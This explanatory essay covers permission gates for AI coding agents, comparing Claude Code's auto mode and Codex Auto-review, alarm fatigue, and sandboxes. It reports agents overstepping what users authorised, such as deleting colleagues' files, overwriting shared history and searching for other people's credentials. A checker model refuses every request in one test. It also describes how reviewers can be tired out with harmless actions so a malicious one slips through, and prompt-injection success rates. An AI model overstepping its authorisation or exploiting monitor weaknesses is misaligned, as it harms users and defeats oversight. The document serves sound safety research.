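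Herley (2009) made a similar argument about security advice in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people act rationally when they ignore the advice, even though experts often call them lazy for choosing weak passwords and ignoring warnings. In his view, the effort of following the advice far outweighs the losses from attacks that it prevents. One of his examples is the warning a browser shows when it can't confirm a website's identity. As far as Herley could tell, every one of these warnings was a false alarm (abstract reprinted in Schneier, 2009, *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*).

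Attention also fades without any such calculation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. The brain's response weakened from the second showing onward, though attention recovers after a break. People who get used to dismissing warnings in one program may also dismiss similar ones in another.

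### Hospitals, Windows Vista and bug reports

Hospitals have had this problem for years. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent text messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A patient brushing their teeth can set off a false alarm. Nurses with research training checked 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

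Drew and colleagues write that staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. In a case the press reported in 2010, a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them.

Nurses ignore some alarms more than others, though. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses took less than a minute on average to respond to alarms that needed action, and responded fastest to those for lethal heart rhythms. Their responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift. Nurses can probably tell which alarms matter partly from the type of alarm and what they know about the patient. A user who sees the same approval box for every command has less information for judging which commands need attention.

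Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in 2007, asked for approval before a program changed the system. According to Microsoft's own figures in Fathi's *User Account Control*, users at first saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions. An update and software that needed fewer approvals brought this down to a third, but the share of prompts that home administrators approved rose from 89% to 91%. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt. Fathi, the vice president responsible for the core of Windows, worried that people were approving out of habit.

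Windows Vista's permission prompts were on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%, even though people loudly hated them. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reported these figures after using data from 9 million sessions to check a magazine editor's claim that most users switched the prompts off almost immediately. Users approving prompts carelessly may have been a bigger problem than users switching them off.

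The annoyance also did some good. Software companies rewrote programs that requested more access than they needed, and the number of programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149. The pressure on these companies resembles the incentive Arcuri described for companies that bear the burden of proof. Microsoft promised 29% fewer prompts in the next version, Windows 7, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Microsoft also added settings between on and off, the only two choices in Vista according to its *What's New in User Account Control*.

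Programmers react to false alarms in much the same way. Coverity sells a tool that searches code for bugs without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey and colleagues, 2010), its developers write that people started to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. Real bugs got lost among the false reports. Programmers who no longer trusted the tool then dismissed any report they found hard to understand, which lowered their trust further. Some people gave up on the tool straight away if the first three or so reports were false.

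Coverity aimed to keep false reports below 20% and usually chose to reduce false reports rather than find more bugs. For many years it left out checks for bugs that occur when parts of a program run at the same time because, although the tool could find them, many users couldn't follow the explanations. The 30% figure comes from the company's experience with customers, not from an experiment.

Keeping false alarms below 30% of all blocks is very hard when harm is rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of a set of dangerous ones. If an agent took 100,000 actions, of which 100 were dangerous, the classifier would correctly block 83 and wrongly block about 400. Roughly five out of six blocks would then be false alarms. To bring that share down to 30%, the classifier would have to block no more than about 1 in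 2,800 harmless actions.

### What Claude Code's users approve

In its original default mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these prompts. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different design, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure carelessness.

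In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that their attention slipped as they got used to the agent, that they approved familiar prompts without much thought, and that they sometimes didn't check at all when they were in a hurry. An agent developer would be wrong to take their approvals as a sign of growing trust.

A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules approve a single harmless tool, but many approve anything written in a language such as Python, which in practice means nearly any command. Under these broad rules, some of the most dangerous commands can run without a prompt even though the gate is still on.

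People who switch off approvals may still be supervising the agent. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and do so more as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, though The Decoder describes this increase as small. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single call.

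*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the script do whatever its author wrote. These counts don't show how much riskier it is to work without approvals, because nobody knows how many sessions without them ended without damage.

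### Planting dangerous commands

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

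The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of the drop. But Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to plant the command. If testers who clicked quickly also saw more prompts, the later figure could be lower partly because it includes more of those testers.

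Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results supported a change it wanted to make. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer working on a live customer database might read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real dangerous commands can be harder to spot.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was.

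People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. The one they most often let through was a phone call to the airport, which many people might not mind. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

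The conditions were much easier than in Anthropic's test. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, the prompts described them in plain language, and most participants finished in about 11 minutes, too soon to get very tired. Together, the two results suggest that people can review actions reasonably well when there are few prompts and many of them matter.

But showing fewer prompts isn't enough by itself. Another of Yan's groups first set rules to allow, forbid or be asked each time about four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions in those prompts, compared with 40.3% for people who saw every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the reason is unclear. Yan also recruited some participants only for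 this group, so the comparison wasn't fully randomized.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when reviewers tire. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate asked about all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through. The exact figures depend on invented numbers, but any reviewer who tires will have some limit of this kind.

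An attacker could exploit that limit by tiring the reviewer with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, a gate that asks for approval of 88% of routine actions lets a malicious action through 40% of the time if the attacker first makes the agent propose 50 harmless ones. If the gate asks for approval of only 26%, the reviewer doesn't tire until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

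### When a looser gate prevents more harm

Suppose a strict gate stops 95% of harm while it is on, but 40% of users switch it off. If harm is spread evenly among users, the gate stops 57% of it overall (0.60 × 95%). If a looser gate stops 80% of harm while it is on and 5% of users switch it off, it stops 76% overall (0.95 × 80%), even though it misses four times as much harm as the strict gate while on.

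The strict gate is better only if few enough people disable it. If a share d of users switch it off, it stops (1 − d) × 95% of harm. This equals the looser gate's 76% when

d = 1 − 76/95 = 20%.

| Users who switch off the strict gate | Harm it stops overall | Better gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | strict |
| 12% | 84% | strict |
| 20% | 76% | equal |
| 25% | 71% | looser |
| 40% | 57% | looser |

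The 12% row matches the share of consumer sessions in which Vista's prompts were off, and the 25% row matches the share of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. The two rates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, so an operator can't choose a gate based on experience with earlier products alone and would have to measure how many of its own users switch the gate off.

Counting users can also mislead, because people who use an agent heavily see more prompts and are probably more likely to disable them. If the 40% of users who switch off the strict gate do 60% of the risky work, the gate covers only the remaining 40% of that work and stops only 38% of harm (0.40 × 95%). So d in the formula should be the share of harm that would occur with the gate off, which is harder to measure than the share of users.

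The model also assumes that the gate refuses harmful actions outright. If it asks a person instead, the reviewer's catch rate matters as well. A gate that sends 95% of harmful actions to reviewers who catch 13.6% of those stops only about 13% of them overall, even if nobody switches it off.

Offering both gates, much as Windows 7 offered intermediate settings, could stop more harm than offering either alone. Suppose the 40% of users who would turn off the strict gate can switch to the looser one, and 5% of them turn that off too. The two gates together then stop about 87% of harm (57% + 0.40 × 76%). Some people who would have kept the strict gate may also choose the looser one, but even if everyone did, the total would fall only to 76%, compared with 57% for the strict gate alone.

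### Forbidding people to switch it off

Supporters of strict gates can reply that an operator doesn't have to provide an off switch. Companies already restrict what their staff can change. On Vista, an administrator could set the computer to refuse ordinary users' attempts to change the system. Anthropic lets administrators fix the default mode for a whole organisation and list actions that the classifier must never approve, even if a user asks. If nobody can disable the strict gate in the example, it stops 95% of harm and is clearly better than the looser one.

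The company then has to accept the work lost to false blocks or pay people to handle exceptions quickly. If those people are slow, employees have a reason to bypass the gate by running a refused command themselves or using another agent that the company doesn't control. The same break-even point applies here, so the company would have done better with the looser gate if more than 20% of the harm moves outside this one. It may not find out, because work done elsewhere doesn't appear in the gate's records. An approved way to make exceptions, such as Rust's "unsafe" blocks, at least keeps them visible.

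A company can stop its employees from switching off a gate that asks for approval, but they can still click "approve" without reading the prompts. A ban on switching gates off therefore works better for gates that refuse than for gates that ask. And people who use an agent on their own computer have no administrator to impose a ban.

### Making the gate more precise

The other reply is that people switch off bad gates, so developers should build better ones, as browser makers did with security warnings. Early warnings generally failed to protect people, but *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) calls modern ones "extremely effective", citing a study of more than 25 million browser warnings about malware and fake websites. Browsers now interrupt the user with a full-page warning where some once showed only a small icon. People evidently don't ignore every warning,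 even after years of seeing them.

Reducing false blocks often means missing more harm. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier, which rechecks whatever the first stage flagged, cuts false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions. But it also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through, from 6.6% to 17% in a set of real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% in a set of artificial attempts to leak data. The real set had only 52 actions, so the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

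The cautious first stage alone would stop 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, compared with 83% for the full classifier. By the break-even formula, it would stop more dangerous actions overall only if fewer than about 11% of users disabled it (1 − 83/93.4), assuming nobody switched off the full classifier. But it would also block about 20 times as many harmless actions, so more than 11% of users would probably disable it.

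Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The tester study suggests that careful reviewers are rare, at least among people answering dozens of prompts in a row.

Developers can sometimes reduce missed harms by giving a gate more information. After Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report whether false blocks increased. Better wording can also help human reviewers. When Microsoft tested new designs for its Windows prompts, 83% of participants could say why a prompt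 had appeared, up from 13%.

Sandboxing can avoid many prompts, because an agent confined to a few files can work there without asking. But Anthropic describes sandboxes as hard to maintain, since somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. If the operator doesn't keep up with this work, users can't finish their tasks and have the same reason as before to switch the protection off.

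## Can one system deny some actions by default and allow others?

A gate doesn't need the same default for every action. The threshold formula tolerates far more risk for rewording a sentence than for deleting a database, so an operator can allow edits unless something looks wrong, and block deletions unless somebody has shown them to be safe. Nobody can estimate B and L for every command, so practical designs sort actions by features that are easier to check: whether anyone can reverse the effects, how far they reach and whose property they touch. On the shared drive, the sorting might look like this:

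| Proposed action | Reversible? | Reach | Owner | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a document that has a version history | yes | one file | the user | allow |
| Delete a draft the agent made an hour ago | no | one file | nobody else | allow |
| Delete a contract from 2019 | no | one file | the legal team | block unless the user names it |
| Share a folder with contractors | partly | people outside the company | the company | block unless the user names it |

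Deleting the agent's own draft is irreversible but harms nobody. The company can revoke the contractors' access to a shared folder in seconds, but they will still know whatever they have already read.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if undoing it stays within a budget. A shopping agent could then add an item to a cart without approval, but would need approval to place an order that is expensive to return.

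Some designs sort actions by score. In *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules rate the risk of each tool call from 0 to 1, and deleting a whole database scores 0.95. The system runs calls with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and has a second model judge those in between. This is similar to the doctors' two cut-offs, except that the designers assign the scores rather than measuring probabilities.

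### Which parts of auto mode deny by default?

Claude Code's auto mode is a mixed design with published error rates. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 and has since made it the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks:

1. Rules that the user or company wrote in advance settle most of the actions they match.
2. Reading files and editing files in the project folder need no review, apart from changes to certain protected files and the first read outside the folder.
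3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate language model.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides.

Anthropic allows edits to project files because people can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions. Its classifier follows lists of rules written in plain English. By default, it blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but allows it to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session. Both deletions may be irreversible, so the distinction depends on whether the agent created what it is deleting.

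Most of these blocks are soft, so the user can lift them by naming the exact action. A hard denial stays in force whatever the user says. The built-in hard denial covers sending private data or secrets outside the company, but it isn't a guarantee because the classifier may fail to recognise that an action does this. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends "deny" rules, which ordinary code enforces before the classifier runs.

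The parts of auto mode have different defaults:

| What is unclear | What happens | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an ordinary edit inside the project is harmful | the edit runs without review | permissive |
| Whether a new kind of command is dangerous | it generally runs if it fits no blocked category | permissive |
| Whether a destination is trusted | the classifier treats it as external | deny |
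| Whether the user agreed to a dangerous action | the classifier assumes not | deny |
| What the verdict is, because the classifier gave none | the action doesn't run | deny |

Automated runs with nobody watching are stricter still. Unless the operator chooses another mode, they start in manual mode and block any call that needs approval but wasn't approved in advance.

### How accurate is the classifier?

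The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, while its second stage reasons step by step. The error rates mentioned earlier come from three sets of test cases, which Anthropic described in March 2026:

| | False blocks in 10,000 real tool calls | Missed harms in 52 real overeager actions | Missed harms in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
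| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but exceeds what the user authorised. For example, an agent that gets a login error might search the computer for other people's credentials.

The value of the second stage depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much harm they do. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of a million actions, the second stage then releases about 81,000 harmless ones and about 104 dangerous ones. This reduces expected loss if a missed harm is less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. That is plausible if the harm is a deleted test file, but not if it is a deleted customer database.

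The false-block rate is fairly precise, since 40 errors in 10,000 calls give a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate is less precise because it is based on only about nine misses in 52 actions, which gives a standard error of √(0.17 × 0.83 / 52), or about 5 percentage points. The range of 9% to 30% given earlier is the Wilson interval, which suits small samples but accounts only for chance, not for how the actions were selected. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

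### Why the classifier misreads consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), and the agent overwrote the project's shared history. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but none of the changes it tried helped more than they hurt.

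A model that knows more about dangerous commands wouldn't solve this problem, because the missing fact is about what the user wants. Two independent tests deliberately used requests that leave this fact out. In one of them, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 128 such tasks, and auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. Of all the actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. Among the 160 actions it did review, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues don't see a contradiction between these figures and Anthropic's 17%, and attribute the gap to the different kind of work.

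Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave the same tasks to three products. In one, a user asks for the removal of old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers, without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files and the checker approves. After the researchers added a sentence limiting the request to the user's own files, the checker blocked the same deletion. They did this for all the recorded actions and asked each checker again:

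| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, vague request | Same actions, scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked, vague request | Same actions, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures for out-of-scope actions come from only 24 cases, but the figures changed in the same direction for all three products. Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a checker stricter usually reduces one and increases the other.

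The high miss rates for vague requests partly result from how the benchmark defines a miss. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so no checker could have applied it. A strict default-deny gate would have blocked these actions as undetermined, along with many legitimate ones that looked the same. In the original runs, Codex blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the legitimate ones, so its refusals did not separate the two.

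Yang and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, as Claude Code's checker. Misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the scope helped the agents as well as the checkers. In 384 new runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. But the researchers wrote the scope statements from the answer key. Real users would forget some restrictions, and nobody has measured how much an incomplete statement helps.

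### What changed after March

Anthropic now tells the classifier whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Anthropic also reports results for the changes prompted by Apollo Research. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the changed classifier caught about half of those it would previously have missed, but missed about 2% of those it would previously have caught.

The list of blocked categories has grown too. In March, Anthropic counted more than twenty rules, and the current documentation lists about 45, although the two lists may divide the rules differently. Recent additions cover the host machine's credentials and links that contain the data being shared. Like Ranum's antivirus lists, this list needs a new entry for each new kind of harm.

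Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In March, auto mode blocked agents from sending changes directly to a project's main branch, the version everyone works from. It now allows this in the repository where the agent is working, unless the content breaks another rule.

### What a sandbox can't cover

A sandbox denies access to anything outside a boundary and allows nearly everything inside it. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved websites. By default, they can read most of the computer. The operating system enforces these limits on every program a command starts, which TACIT's compiler couldn't do. No model has to judge whether a command is dangerous.

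A sandbox can't distinguish useful actions from harmful ones inside its boundary. An agent confined to the shared drive couldn't email the payroll sheet to a stranger, but it could delete the legal folder. The sandbox also checks which website the agent contacts, but not what it sends there. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, so its file-editing tools and control of desktop applications depend on separate permission checks.

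The sandbox has a permissive default of its own. If it can't start, for example because some software is missing, Claude Code warns the user and runs commands without it, unless the operator has chosen to make this an error. If a command doesn't work inside the sandbox, the agent can ask to run it outside, and the request then goes through the normal permission checks. Companies can turn this option off.

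### How Codex divides the work

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox blocks network access by default and usually confines the agent to the current workspace. Actions within those limits run without review. When Codex needs to go beyond them, it asks for approval, and in Auto-review mode a second agent decides instead of the user.

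*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

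| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | file reads and project edits | anything the sandbox allows, including commands |
| Goes to a second model | most other actions | requests to cross the boundary |
| Evidence the second model gets | user's messages and the agent's tool calls | the same, plus tool outputs and the agent's visible messages |
| Repeated denials | user takes over after 3 in a row or 20 in total | the turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 |
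| Vendor's false-block figure | 0.4% of real tool calls | about 0.9% of boundary requests |
| Vendor's missed-harm figure | 17% of 52 real overeager actions | 9.7% of artificial overeager actions |

The last two rows don't show which product is safer, because each company used its own test cases. Codex's 0.9% is measured only on the small share of actions that reach the reviewer, and amounts to less than 0.1% of all actions.

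Anthropic withholds tool outputs from the second model because a web page or file could contain instructions meant to mislead it. OpenAI includes them, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second model that can also look up missing facts itself.

Yang and colleagues tested checkers with and without this information. A command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier output. When the request stated which jobs the agent could cancel, checkers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. Across all the tasks, seeing the outputs didn't reduce misses when the request was vague. Knowing who owns a job helps only if the checker also knows whose jobs the agent may cancel. These tests of missed harm contained no planted instructions, so they don't measure the risk Anthropic is trying to avoid.

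An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used planted instructions as attacks. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without the gate, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Part of that drop may be due to the sandbox, which full access also removes.

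### Harmless steps that do harm together

A gate that sorts actions one at a time can miss leaks that take several steps, such as the payroll sheet leak described earlier. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a gate that tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once the agent has read data, the gate treats every action that could send data out as irreversible and prompts the user before allowing it, unless the destination is on an approved list.

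They applied this rule to recordings of agents under attack, including 29 runs in which they could link a successful attack to one action. A simpler gate that only distinguished reading from writing would have prompted the user about that action in 18 of those runs, and the gate with a memory would have done so in all 29. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate with a memory increased the number of prompts only from 1,895 to 1,904. The 11 additional prompts in the attacked runs all came from counting web page requests as possible leaks, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The recordings also can't show whether users would have refused the actions.

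Auto mode handles some sequences of actions by judging linked commands as a single action and showing the classifier earlier tool calls that could have changed something. When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier reviews the assignment, then each action, and finally the whole history. The last review can only add a warning, since the actions have already run.

### Actions that only look reversible

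Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 fully restorable. If these ratings are roughly right, a gate that allows only reversible changes will block most of those 203 tools.

The ratings are disputable, though. Tool makers can attach their own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes and found that 118 of 481 differed from their own ratings. For 20 tools, the makers' labels would have let an action run where the researchers' ratings required approval, and for 41 tools the labels would have required approval where the ratings did not. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe.

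Their experiments show how an undo can fail. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's mistake but also erased a colleague's later edits. In the version-control system Git, a command that normally undoes the agent's last saved change instead removed a colleague's newer change from the history and left the agent's in place. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if the two had edited different paragraphs, but a person had to resolve the conflict if they had edited the same line.

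Auto mode's rule for project edits has a similar weakness. If an agent overwrites an afternoon of changes that hadn't been saved to version control, version control alone can't restore them.

A checker may also accept reversibility in place of permission. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests that stated the scope, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk, but approved 16 of them. Its explanations for 15 of the 16 mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small. It blocked all 46 that it rated poorly authorised and high-risk. An expected-loss calculation can justify allowing a low-risk action, but here the loss could fall on a colleague who never agreed to the risk.

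### Exceptions that accumulate

Every gate of this kind needs exceptions, and people have more reason to add them than to remove them. Adding one fixes a false block that is interrupting someone's work, whereas an exception that is no longer needed causes no trouble until it lets a harmful action through. If each of 50 exceptions has an independent 1% chance of covering a harmful action, there is a 39% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>).

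Settings can also expand the list of allowed actions. Claude Code's sandbox combines the writable folders listed in the company's, project's and user's settings, so any of the three can add folders. In auto mode, employees can add exceptions to the company's soft denials, and Anthropic warns that these denials are therefore not a firm boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had written exceptions broad enough to allow almost any program in a common programming language.

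Both companies try to limit the damage. Auto mode suspends the broadest exceptions while it is on, and its set-up tool offers to delete some dangerous ones. A user's approval in conversation normally covers one action. In Codex, a user who overrules a denial gets one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again and can still refuse. When the same harmless request comes up repeatedly, OpenAI advises operators to adjust the sandbox, for example by adding one specific folder, so that the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving it. Operators could also give each exception an expiry date, so that someone would have to justify keeping it.

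## Could open-ended agents be required to prove their actions safe?

A compiler can prove that an agent's program leaks no secrets, but it can't prove that running the program will do no harm. Some researchers want to hold the most powerful AI systems to this higher standard, allowing them to act only after proving that the effects will be acceptable. This would be a form of default-deny that requires the strongest kind of evidence.

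In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed making harm physically impossible, since even the cleverest AI system must obey the laws of physics. Tegmark outlines the method in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes a specification, and a powerful AI system builds a tool and proves that the tool meets it. People can check the proof with a program that, according to Tegmark, needs only 350 lines of Python, so they don't have to understand the tool or trust the system that built it.

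Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to prove much about them directly. Tegmark proposes letting a network learn a task and then having software rewrite what it learned as ordinary code. He and Ziming Liu tried this on a network that had learned to add binary numbers. Their software turned the network into a Python program, and they proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly. Such a proof requires an exact definition of a correct result, which exists for addition but not for a request like "tidy the shared drive."

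In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro suggests a gate that would require a language model to supply a proof with each solution. This is close to Necula's proof-carrying code, except that the specification would also cover effects outside the computer.

### Three parts, each with its own scale

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, bring together this and several similar proposals. Each proposal has a world model, a specification and a verifier, which compares the first two and produces the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

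Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone can show that an AI system is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4%.

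The paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | Level 1: a neural network that nobody can inspect | Level 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | Level 2: plain-language rules that an AI system interprets | Level 3: formal rules for a few limited properties | Level 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
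| Verifier (0–10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever | Level 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. At level 8, the verifier can stop after a limited time and calculate how much it has left unchecked. The three scales are separate, so a system can rank high on one and low on another. Claude Code's auto mode has a level 2 specification, because a language model interprets rules in plain English. TACIT's rule about secrets is closer to level 3. TACIT's compiler gives a much stronger guarantee than a classifier can, but only for that one property.

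### A power-grid adjustment

Suppose an agent manages two power lines that supply a town. Line A can safely carry 500 megawatts and line B 400. The agent wants to set line A to 300 for the next 15 minutes and let line B carry the rest. In a much simplified version of the framework, the gate would check this in three steps:

1. The world model gives the possible demand over the next 15 minutes as anything from 600 to 680 megawatts, and allows for a meter error of up to 10.
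2. The specification requires both lines to stay within their limits.
3. The verifier works out the worst case for line B, which is 680 − 300 + 10 = 390 megawatts. This is below 400, and line A is also within its limit, so the gate allows the adjustment for 15 minutes.

If the agent had proposed setting line A to 280, the worst case for line B would have been 410 megawatts. The gate would have blocked the change, and a simpler backup controller would have kept the old setting. If demand had then turned out to be only 640, this would have been a false block.

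While the adjustment is in force, a monitor compares actual demand with the model. If demand reaches 685 megawatts, the model was wrong, and the monitor switches control to the backup. Line B is then carrying at most 395 megawatts, so the backup still has a little time to act.

A real grid has far more parts, and a neural network may control some of them. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann suggests using certificates for such systems. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence shows that a system has the desired property. It is hard to find but easier to check. One classic kind works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the marble can only roll downhill, it will never climb over the rim. If an AI system finds a similar quantity for the grid that starts below a danger level and never rises, a checker can confirm that the grid will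 stay out of danger.

The proof guarantees only that the two lines stay within their limits. It would still be valid if the agent kept them there by cutting off a hospital.

### Does a proof about a model apply to the world?

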